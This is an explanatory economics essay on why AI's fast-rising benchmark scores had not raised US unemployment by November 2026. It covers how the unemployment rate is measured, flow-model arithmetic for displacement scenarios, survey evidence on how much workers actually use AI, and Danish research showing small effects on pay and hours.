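# Why AI's rising capabilities have not yet shown up in the unemployment rate

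## What is the puzzle, and how is unemployment counted?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much skilled work that they couldn't do in 2024, and some of the people who build them have warned that mass unemployment will follow. It hasn't yet in the United States, where most of the data and debate come from. The unemployment rate there was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), down from 4.5 percent a year earlier.

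AI's progress is easy to document. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level questions, some of which would take a specialist several days. In July 2025 the best model got 6.3 percent of them right, and most of the leading models got none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). By September 2026 the best score was 97.6 percent, which OpenAI reported for its model GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

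The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* is a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. The revision hardly affects the comparison, because even if the 2025 models had been wrongly marked down on all 19 faulty problems, the best of them would have solved only about a tenth of the other 31.

Progress in software has been about as steep. The research organisation METR rates models by their "time horizon", the length of task (timed by how long a human expert needs for it) at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and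 a half months later. The twelve-hour estimate is loose, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports fast improvement and growing difficulty in measuring it.

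The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work closer to what most people do for a living than mathematics problems or self-contained coding tasks. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, which created the index, give AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a new best score of 15.8 percent, which Import AI (2026) dates to July 2026. The best score therefore rose sixfold in nine months, but the best agent still fell short on roughly five projects in six. The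 index also excludes any work that involves dealing directly with a client.

None of this would make low unemployment puzzling if nobody had expected AI to raise it. Plenty of people did. In May 2025, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. (The wording is a paraphrase by the reporters, though Amodei also described in his own words a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy booms and a fifth of people have no job.)

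That window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so it is still open. In the Axios account, business leaders notice the savings almost overnight and act en masse, so unemployment would stay flat and then jump. A rate of 4.0 percent therefore does not refute Amodei's prediction. But unemployment would have to rise to two and a half times its current level in the remaining three and a half years just to reach the bottom of the range, and over the past year it has fallen. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, the first group to check for white-collar job losses, the rate fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent.

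Amodei's position has changed since then, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a general substitute for human labour. In May he suggested that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people expand the remaining 10 percent, and in June he said that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment and that he did not expect it to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year.

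People outside the company read the data similarly, even those who expect trouble later. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Goldman Sachs economists, who noted that the year began with fears of AI layoffs but the layoff rate stayed historically low. They expect displacement to have a larger impact only after 2027. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) argues that most other things going on in the economy, such as tariffs and the Iran war, ought to be bad for employment, so it is hard to name a lucky event that could be offsetting the damage from AI. The exception he allows is AI itself, which may be creating work as well as destroying it.

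The economist Robert Solow made a similar complaint in 1987, when he said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s.

### How the rate is made

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, or household survey, which the Census Bureau conducts every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to the latter's *Handbook of Methods*. The survey began in 1940. Interviewers ask a sample of households (roughly 60,000, according to a Macmillan textbook) a fixed set of questions about what people have been doing recently. A computer program later classifies people based on the recorded answers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Interviewers don't ask people whether they are unemployed or decide who counts as unemployed.

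Every civilian aged 16 or over who lives outside an institution ends up in one of three groups:

- **Employed** people have a job. Part-time workers count, and so do the self-employed, farm workers and unpaid workers in a family business.
- **Unemployed** people have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks.
- People **outside the labour force** are everyone else. Many are retired, studying or looking after children, but the group also includes people who would like a job and have stopped looking.

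The labour force is the employed plus the unemployed, and the unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force. In November 2026 there were 163.637 million employed and 6.868 million unemployed people, which makes a labour force of 170.505 million:

6.868 ÷ 170.505 = 0.0403, or 4.0 percent.

A second ratio, the labour force participation rate, is the labour force as a share of that whole civilian population. The figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for the two Novembers, in millions where they are not percentages, are these:

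| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian population, 16 and over | 274.633 | 275.799 |
| Employed | 163.760 | 163.637 |
| Unemployed | 7.781 | 6.868 |
| Labour force | 171.541 | 170.505 |
| Outside the labour force | 103.092 | 105.294 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Participation rate | 62.5% | 61.8% |

Someone who gives up looking for work drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, so the unemployment rate falls even though nobody has found a job. If a million of November's unemployed had stopped searching, the rate would have been 3.5 percent. In the table, the number of unemployed people fell by 913,000 over the year while the number of people with jobs also fell slightly, which was possible only because participation dropped.

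Jobless people whose benefits have run out still count as unemployed while they are looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that the government does not get the rate by counting people on unemployment benefits, though this is a common belief. New benefit claims are a separate weekly series, and they are also low. Lichtenberg reports that their four-week average was 195,000 in early November 2026, the lowest in the history of the series according to Goldman.

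The other half of the monthly jobs report comes from the payroll survey, also called the establishment survey, in which statisticians ask employers how many people are on their payrolls. The headline number of jobs the economy added last month is the change in that total, as Macmillan's *Measuring Joblessness* explains. The survey counts jobs, so a person with two jobs appears twice, and it leaves out farms and the self-employed. It also can't produce an unemployment rate, because employers don't know who is out of work and looking for a job.

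In November 2026 payrolls fell by 6,000, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes as essentially no change. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Payrolls had grown by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous twelve months. In the same release, the bureau cut its earlier estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs. The report also showed a low unemployment rate. Both figures can be right, because hiring can stall without raising unemployment when few additional people are looking for work.

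### From capability to unemployment

Three terms are easy to run together here. *AI exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *AI adoption* is the actual use of AI by firms or workers. A bookkeeper whose employer has never paid for an AI tool may be in a highly exposed occupation and have no adoption around them at all. *Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of demand for a kind of worker, because a machine does the work. (The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whom Smith quotes, speak of a "displacement effect" when machines take over *tasks*. That is a weaker thing, since a worker can lose several tasks and keep the job.)

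The expectation that better AI will raise unemployment assumes a series of steps. AI becomes capable of some work, firms use it for that work, they then need fewer workers, people lose their jobs, and the household survey counts those people as unemployed. Any of these steps can fail to happen, and a low unemployment rate alone doesn't show which one failed.

The link between AI capability and unemployment may break at the first step, between capability and use. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate an eight-hour working day. METR's tasks are well specified and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can grade. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest on its own capability index, on tasks from its staff's actual work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*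 that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. An employer with similar results would have good reason to keep its staff, however well the models scored in mathematics.

Firms that use AI may still need as many people as before. Smith says software engineers now write less code by hand and spend the time deciding what to ask for, checking the output and fitting it into products. Software developers' share of US employment has been rising. Part of McCrory's explanation, Lichtenberg reports, is that the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations contains no job for which Claude handles every task, so someone still has to do the rest.

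Employers who need fewer workers can also wait for people to leave and not replace them, instead of firing anyone. In the Axios scenario, companies first stop opening new positions and filling vacant ones, and only later replace the workers they have. In September 2026 there were 5.4 million hires, which Lichtenberg describes as stagnant, and 1.6 million layoffs, or 1 percent of payrolls. Those figures would fit an early stage of that scenario and an ordinary slow job market equally well. Managers may also keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. Lichtenberg notes that the political writer Richard Hanania lists eight, including having someone to share the blame with and not wanting to feel like a bad person.

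Someone who loses a job to AI may never be counted as unemployed. A paralegal laid off after their firm hands document review to an AI system might find another job before the next round of survey interviews. If the only work available is three days a week in a shop, the survey counts the paralegal as employed, along with the 4.5 million people who were working part time in November 2026 but wanted full-time jobs. A paralegal who retires early or gives up looking for work is counted as outside the labour force, a group that in November included 5.5 million people who said they wanted a job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

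Both of those groups shrank over the month, though one month's change is weak evidence. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks is more useful, since most newly laid-off workers who start looking for a job pass through that group. It was 1.9 million, 623,000 fewer than a year before. It therefore seems more likely that there were few layoffs than that the survey missed a wave of them, although this number excludes anyone who lost or left a job and did not then look for another.

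## How many displaced workers does it take to raise the unemployment rate?

People who lose their jobs count as unemployed only while they are looking for work, so AI's effect on the unemployment rate depends on both how many people it displaces and how long they search. One percentage point of November's labour force is about 1.7 million people. If the average search takes a little over three months, about 510,000 additional people would have to lose their jobs every month to keep the rate one point higher. If the average search takes six months, the number falls to about 280,000 a month.

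### A model with two flows

Economists often reason about this with a simple model in which everyone in the labour force is either employed or unemployed. Each month a share *s* of the employed lose their jobs (the separation rate) and a share *f* of the unemployed find one (the job-finding rate). If *u* is the unemployment rate, the employed make up 1 − *u* of the labour force, and the two monthly flows are:

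people becoming unemployed = *s* × (1 − *u*)

people finding jobs = *f* × *u*

When the first flow is larger, unemployment rises. But *f* is a share of the unemployed, so as their number grows, more of them find jobs each month, until the second flow has caught up with the first. At that point *s* × (1 − *u*) equals *f* × *u*, and solving for *u* gives

*u* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

Suppose that 1.25 percent of employed people lose their jobs each month (*s*) and 30 percent of unemployed people find one (*f*). These values are illustrative, chosen to match the unemployment rate in November 2026. The unemployment rate *u* is then 1.25 ÷ 31.25, or 4.0 percent. About 2 million people lose jobs every month and about 2 million unemployed people find them, so the rate stays the same. The average search lasts 1 ÷ 0.30 months, or about 3.3 months.

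If AI raises *s* by a tenth of a point, to 1.35 percent, about 164,000 more people lose their jobs each month, and the unemployment rate settles at 4.3 percent. If *s* instead stays at 1.25 percent and *f* falls from 30 to 27 percent, the rate settles at 4.4 percent, although nobody has lost a job they would otherwise have kept. An employer who stops filling vacancies because AI does the work can raise unemployment in this way without laying anyone off.

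With these values, the gap between the actual unemployment rate and the rate at which it will settle shrinks by about 31 percent a month, so two thirds of the gap is gone after three months and nearly 90 percent after six. If AI had pushed up job losses in the spring of 2026 and nothing else had changed, most of the effect would have been visible by the autumn. A long delay between AI's progress and a rise in unemployment must therefore have another cause, such as slow adoption.

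The model leaves out people who enter or leave the labour force. A displaced worker who retires isn't counted as unemployed, so the model would overstate the effect of that job loss. It also omits a graduate who starts looking for work and finds none, because that person becomes unemployed without having lost a job.

It also gives every unemployed person the same chance of finding work, which is wrong. If that chance were 30 percent a month for everyone, only about 11 percent of the unemployed would have been out of work for 27 weeks or more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 28 percent in November. Some people search for far longer than average, and workers in shrinking occupations are probably among them, so 3.3 months may be too short an estimate for people displaced by AI.

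### Fifteen million workers, quickly or slowly

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, has estimated that AI will displace about 15 million American workers over a decade, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. That is more than twice the 6.9 million people who are unemployed now, but it averages only 125,000 a month. If each displaced worker searches for 3.3 months, about 410,000 are unemployed because of AI at any one time, which adds 0.24 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

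The same multiplication (people displaced per month, times months of search, divided by the labour force) gives the following increases in the rate, in percentage points:

| 15 million displaced over | Displaced per month | 3.3-month search | 6-month search | 12-month search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 125,000 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| Two years | 625,000 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The total number of displaced workers is the same in every cell, but the largest effect on the unemployment rate is about eighteen times the smallest. A forecast of how many jobs AI will eliminate is therefore little help in predicting unemployment unless it also includes how quickly the jobs will disappear and how long displaced workers will take to find new ones.

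Goldman's figures fit this arithmetic. Briggs expects AI to raise the unemployment rate by less than one point at its peak if the losses are spread over ten years and most workers find new jobs within a year, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*. The cell for ten years and a twelve-month search gives 0.9 points. An earlier and smaller forecast, in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), was that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of workers and add 0.6 points over a decade, with much larger effects if the displacement came early. According to *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the bank expected an increase of about 1.2 points if adoption was faster or if AI displaced more labour than past technologies had, and 2 points or more if several things went wrong together.

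All of this makes the large assumption that *f* holds steady when more people are looking for work. Employers would have to hire more unemployed people each month just because there are more of them. If the number of unemployed people hired instead stays at 2 million a month, every displaced worker either stays unemployed or takes a job that another unemployed person would have got. Unemployment then grows by 125,000 people a month for as long as the displacement lasts. The unemployment rate would be 0.9 percentage points higher after one year and 8.8 points higher after ten, bringing it to nearly 13 percent. That is within Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent, though it would come well after his deadline.

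The slow version of the forecast could therefore raise the unemployment rate by a quarter of a percentage point or lead to mass unemployment, depending on whether the economy keeps creating work for people. Briggs thinks it will. PYMNTS reports that the US economy already creates 25 to 35 million new jobs a year and that he expects AI to add to them. Displacement of 1.5 million workers a year is about 4 to 6 percent of that, so job creation would not have to speed up much to absorb them. But the faster pace would have to last ten years, and the displaced workers would have to be able to do the new jobs.

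Briggs's estimate of AI's present effect is far smaller than any of these scenarios. In mid-2026 he said that AI was reducing payroll growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, according to the Miami Herald. If the higher figure is treated as 15,000 displaced workers a month, each searching for 3.3 months, the unemployment rate rises by 0.03 points. If each searches for a full year, it still rises by only 0.1 points, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the rate to one decimal place.

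### Hiring and firing in autumn 2026

Even without AI, millions of Americans change or lose jobs every month. In October 2026, employers hired 5.4 million people and laid off or dismissed 1.6 million, about the same numbers as in September, according to webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). Another 3.3 million people quit.

(These figures come from employers and don't translate directly into *s* and *f*. Many people who quit go straight to another job and are never unemployed, and many hires are of people who already had a job or were outside the labour force.)

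In the slow scenario, layoffs would rise by about 8 percent if all 125,000 workers displaced each month were laid off. That is less than half the size of an ordinary year-to-year change: layoffs in October were 324,000 lower than a year earlier. A change in a single industry is even harder to see in the total. Layoffs in the information sector, which includes software publishing and the media, rose by 25,000 in October, according to webindia123, but the national total changed little. By contrast, the two-year scenario would add 625,000 layoffs a month, an increase of nearly 40 percent.

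Weekly claims for unemployment benefits are more up to date. New claims fell to 181,000 in the last full week of November, the lowest number since May 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). Thomas Simons, an economist at the financial firm Jefferies, called the number "good, but difficult to trust" because the seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving. The four-week average is more reliable, and it was also very low, at 194,000. Claims had not gone above 230,000 in any week of 2026.

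If AI displaced 125,000 people a month and all of them claimed benefits, there would be about 29,000 more claims a week. That would raise the current average to 223,000, which is still below the highest week of the year, so displacement at this pace could be under way without being detectable in the claims data. If AI displaced 625,000 people a month, there would be about 144,000 more claims a week, and even if only half of those workers claimed, the average would be around 266,000. Claims have not risen like that, so rapid displacement through layoffs is not under way unless a fall in other layoffs of about the same size is offsetting it, which is hard to believe when layoffs are already so rare.

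Employers are laying off few workers, which would normally be a sign of a strong labour market, but they are also hiring few. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) puts the October hiring rate at 3.4 percent of employment and the layoff rate at 1 percent, near its historic low. ABC News notes that people with jobs are secure in such a market, while the unemployed and young people looking for a first job can struggle. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman's economists expect it to last another year and regard it as a slightly softer form of full employment.

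In the flow model, a sluggish market like this can have the same unemployment rate as a livelier one. The rate is 4.0 percent whether *s* is 1.0 percent and *f* is 24 percent, or *s* is 1.25 percent and *f* is 30 percent. But the average search lasts 4.2 months in the sluggish market and 3.3 months in the livelier one, so the same increase in layoffs raises unemployment more in the sluggish market. If layoffs push *s* up by half a percentage point in both, the rate rises to 5.9 percent in the sluggish market and 5.5 percent in the livelier one.

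When hiring slows, unemployment stays flat only if job losses also fall or people stop looking for work. Layoffs have fallen over the past year, but at 1 percent of employment they can't fall much further, so they could do little to offset another drop in hiring if AI caused one. Workers who doubt they could find another job also tend to stay where they are, which leaves fewer openings for others. The quits rate slipped to 2.1 percent in October, which Irwin treats as the one less encouraging number in the report, although 320,000 more people quit than a year earlier.

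Employers are advertising more jobs. The job openings rate reached 4.6 percent in October, its highest since May 2024. Much of the increase came from finance, insurance and professional services, which Irwin describes as among the fields most vulnerable to AI. Hiring hasn't picked up yet, and a vacancy doesn't lower the unemployment rate until someone fills it.

### How long do displaced workers search?

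The examples above assumed search times, but there is now some evidence on the real ones. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs study by the economist Pierfrancesco Mei, published in October 2026. Mei found that people who had lost an AI-exposed job since 2025 searched for about a month longer than people displaced from other jobs, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after the loss.

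The data come from the Displaced Worker Supplement, a set of additional questions in the household survey. Every two years, interviewers ask people who lost a job involuntarily in the previous three years what happened to them next. Mei used the answers of more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Everyone in the comparison had lost a job, so the additional month is not just the difference between being laid off and, say, quitting.

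In this survey, "displaced" covers involuntary job loss in general, not only jobs lost to machines. Mei sorted people by the AI exposure of the job they had lost, but someone can lose an exposed job because the firm ran out of money or moved to another state. The additional month is therefore evidence of how hard it is to find work after losing an exposed job, whatever the cause. It is still informative, because people displaced by AI would be looking for work in the same market. The one-year figure is less reliable, because the latest round of the survey recorded people's employment status in January 2026, when few of those who lost a job in 2025 could have been out of work for a full year.

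Goldman had found the same thing in older data, which makes the result more believable. In a study covered by KTVZ, an Oregon television station, the bank's economists identified occupations that technology had undercut since 1980 and followed the workers through the National Longitudinal Surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly over many years. Those workers could also take a month longer to find a new job.

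Workers aged 35 and over who had lost AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and those under 35 took about three weeks longer. Mei thought the shorter delay for younger workers was encouraging for recent graduates, but Lichtenberg points out that the data cover only people who already had a job.

An extra month of search raises the national unemployment rate only modestly. If the 15 million workers search for 4.3 months instead of 3.3, the ten-year scenario adds 0.32 points to the rate instead of 0.24, and the two-year scenario adds 1.6 instead of 1.2. The effect could grow if the new jobs don't last, because workers who lost them would be looking for work again. In the earlier waves of technological change that Goldman studied, people who had lost a job to technology remained more likely to become unemployed again.

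The slow scenario also looks less harmless when compared with the Displaced Worker Supplement than with the monthly layoff figures. The supplement counted 7.4 million displaced workers over the three years from 2023 to 2025, or about 206,000 a month, so another 125,000 a month would be an increase of 60 percent. The monthly layoff figures are much higher partly because they include every dismissal, even from a job that lasted a few weeks, while the supplement counts people rather than dismissals and relies on what they report up to three years later. A worker who loses a long-held job to AI is probably more like the people in the supplement than like someone whose seasonal job has ended, and will probably take longer to find another job.

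## How much of what AI can do is used at work?

In spring 2026, by workers' own estimates, generative AI (the kind that produces text, code or images on request) saved time equal to about 2 percent of all hours worked in the United States. Headlines about AI's spread usually give much larger numbers because they count the people or firms that use it at all. In the Remote Labor Index, a test that gives AI agents whole freelance projects, the best agent matched a paid professional on 15.8 percent of projects, but few employers give AI a whole project.

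### Users and hours

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the main source on firms, asks a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI in any business function. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest figures: 25.0 percent of establishments use AI, and 28.2 percent expect to be using it within six months. The share using AI was 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

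*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put the share of firms using AI last winter at 18 percent. That figure gives a bakery with four employees the same weight as a bank with 40,000. The share rises to 32 percent when larger employers count for more.

Surveys of workers produce higher figures. Gallup surveys a random sample of employees online. In August 2026, 53 percent said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. A year earlier the figures were 45, 23 and 10 percent, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*. Daily use has grown faster than occasional use, but five in six employees still don't use AI every day. The results also depend on how the question is worded. When the Census Bureau showed workers a list of 11 tasks in March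 2026, 55 percent had used AI for at least one of them, according to its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

Executives give the highest figures. A staff note from the Federal Reserve (2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18 percent of firms used AI. In a survey of workers, 41 percent used generative AI for their jobs. Executives' answers implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. According to TechInformed, the Fed attributes the spread partly to what each survey counts and partly to what the respondents know. An employee can work for a firm that has adopted AI without using it, and a manager may not know how many employees use chatbots.

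None of these figures measures labour. The best American source for that is the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They ask people who use generative AI for work how many days they used it in the previous week and roughly how long they spent on it each day. People answer in ranges, such as one to four hours, so the survey gives a lower and an upper limit. In late 2024, workers spent between 1.3 and 5.4 percent of all work hours using generative AI, according to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary on what the Federal Reserve should monitor.

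The survey's published series now uses the midpoint between the limits, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. By the second quarter of 2026, AI assisted 6.3 percent of work hours, up from 4.1 percent when the series began, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog.

The survey also asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, since time spent working with AI isn't the same as time saved. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts the total saved at 2.2 percent of all work hours in the second quarter, up from 1.4 percent at the end of 2024. People are not very good at this sort of estimate, so the trend is probably more reliable than the level.

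### From users to labour saved

These quantities multiply:

share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent with it × time saved per hour of use = labour saved

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week. If they worked as many hours as everyone else, the 6.3 percent of hours that AI assisted must have been about 16.1 percent of their own hours, or six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Dividing the hours saved by the hours assisted gives 34.4 percent, so an hour with AI saved about 21 minutes of additional work:

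39.2% × 16.1% × 34.4% = 2.2%

The first row of the table below shows this calculation. The other rows change one factor at a time, and then all three together. They are illustrations, not forecasts.

| | Workers using AI | Share of their hours | Time saved per hour of use | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% | 16.1% | 34.4% | 2.2% |
| Every worker uses AI as much as current users do | 100% | 16.1% | 34.4% | 5.5% |
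| Current users spend half their hours with AI | 39.2% | 50% | 34.4% | 6.7% |
| Each hour with AI saves another full hour | 39.2% | 16.1% | 100% | 6.3% |
| All three changes | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Wider use, heavier use and better tools each raise the saving to only 5 to 7 percent on their own. Together they raise it to 50 percent, meaning that people would need to work 50 percent longer to get the same amount done without AI. Slow progress so far is therefore weak evidence that progress will stay slow, since all three changes could happen at the same time.

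Current savings are already large when expressed as jobs. Applied to all 163.6 million employed people, 2.2 percent is the work of about 3.6 million, roughly half the number who are unemployed. But this saving built up over more than three years. Over the past year it grew by 0.36 percentage points, equivalent to just under 50,000 jobs a month. Goldman's slow scenario has AI displacing 125,000 workers a month, so the saving would have to grow two and a half times as fast to match it, even if every saved hour came out of somebody's job. (The survey can't capture work that AI now does with no employee involved, because it asks employed people about their own work.)

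### Do the savings reach pay and hours?

The most careful test of this comes from Denmark, where the tax authorities record earnings and hours for every job each month. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, software developers, customer support specialists and teachers. About 25,000 people answered in late 2023 and about as many in late 2024, and the researchers linked their answers to the tax records. Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, so any effect should have had a chance to appear.

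Simply comparing the pay of users and non-users would be misleading. Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 percent more than similar colleagues, but they had already done so before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The study therefore compares changes, a method that economists call difference-in-differences:

effect = (users' pay after − users' pay before) − (non-users' pay after − non-users' pay before)

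The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the two groups. The remainder is the effect of using chatbots, if the two groups' pay would otherwise have changed in the same way.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI users reported saving an average of 2.8 percent of their work hours, or about an hour a week. The effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 1 percent. Only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gains reached workers' pay.

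An update, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), extends the end of the records from June to December 2024. The estimates are still close to zero but less precise, ruling out only effects above 2 percent. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, saw no change in earnings relative to non-users. When asked, 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had not affected their pay. The only change was that users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often IT support or office work.

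Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces. Total hours at those that encouraged chatbot use changed by the same amount as hours elsewhere, again to within 2 percent. That rules out job cuts much larger than the reported time savings, but the savings were too small for the comparison to show whether employers cut the saved hours. In the 2025 version, 83 percent of workers used chatbots where employers encouraged it and 47 percent did where they didn't. At 2.8 percent per user, chatbots saved 2.3 percent of all hours in the first group of workplaces and 1.3 percent in the second. If employers had cut every saved hour, total hours would have differed by only about 1 percent, which the study can't rule out. There is better evidence that employers weren't cutting those hours, since 85 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

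A comparison between users and non-users also can't detect an effect that hits both equally, such as a hiring freeze by firms that merely expect AI to improve. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such an effect and found that the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark had stayed at about 20 percent. The study's greater limitation now is that its records stop in December 2024, so it covers the first two years of chatbot use but not the much more capable agents that came later.

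### Why use is shallow

Experiments in some of the same occupations had found productivity gains of 15 percent or more, several times what the Danish workers reported, partly because researchers tended to pick the occupations and conditions in which AI helps most. American workers, too, use AI in most occupations but for only some of their tasks. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports answers from nearly 14,000 workers in Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them.

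AI's errors and the time needed to check for them explain some of the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for at work. Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes to write, and one AI draft in five is so bad that the analyst has to start again. If checking a draft takes 20 minutes, the average time falls to 20 + 0.2 × 60, or 32 minutes. If the analyst has to trace every number to its source and checking takes 50 minutes, the average with the same error rate is 62 minutes, which is longer than writing the report without AI.

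In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults, workers reported saving time on only 37 percent of the tasks in which AI did part of the work, according to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*. The share was 53 percent when AI did most or all of the work, but such tasks were rare. Bad output doesn't seem to fully explain why AI often didn't save time, since workers used 66 percent of outputs unchanged or with minor edits. Writing the instructions and reading the result also take time, and some people may use AI to improve their work rather than finish it faster.

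In some occupations, how serious a mistake is matters more than how often mistakes happen. Only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, although 61 percent would be expected to based on their tasks. Equitable Growth points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in this kind of work. In Denmark, outright bans on chatbots had become rare by late 2024 but persisted among financial advisers, who handle sensitive data, and lawyers, who need accurate facts. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the firm is still liable for those that remain, so it may keep a person checking the work long after the average quality is good enough.

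Old computer systems are another obstacle. A worker can paste text into a chatbot without connecting it to other software, but an AI agent that handles refunds needs access to the customer database, the payment system and the refund rules. Humlum and Vestergaard note that customer support specialists and financial advisers often work inside established IT systems, where they have less room to bring in a chatbot themselves. They also cite an experiment with Microsoft's Copilot in which people mostly used the assistant for tasks they could do without coordinating with colleagues.

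To get past that point, managers have to change how work is organised, and few have changed much. In August 2026, 49 percent of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26 percent said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. In May, 14 percent of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done there.

Learning to use AI also takes time. Among American workers who do similar tasks, some use AI for a much larger share of those tasks than others, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience explains more of it, with people who have used generative AI for at least six months using it for a larger share of their work. This obstacle should shrink as workers gain experience, even if the models don't improve.

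### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm to use AI takes work, and official statistics mostly don't count what that work produces. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and it moves five of them to training colleagues, connecting AI to its databases and rewriting procedures. Output falls to 95 units while the firm still pays 100 people, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent. The five have made the firm able to use AI, which is valuable but doesn't appear in the output figures. If the same 100 people later make 115 units, measured productivity jumps, and part of the jump is the return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

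Productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this the productivity J-curve in 2021. It is one explanation for Solow's complaint about computers, and it matters for employment because a firm in the dip needs at least as many people as before.

The Danish survey contains signs of this kind of investment. Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote AI, about 8 percent had taken on entirely new tasks, and the share was roughly twice as high among those whose employers did promote it. Of the new AI-related tasks, 26 percent consisted of fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing policies on its use. Another 35 percent involved checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly.

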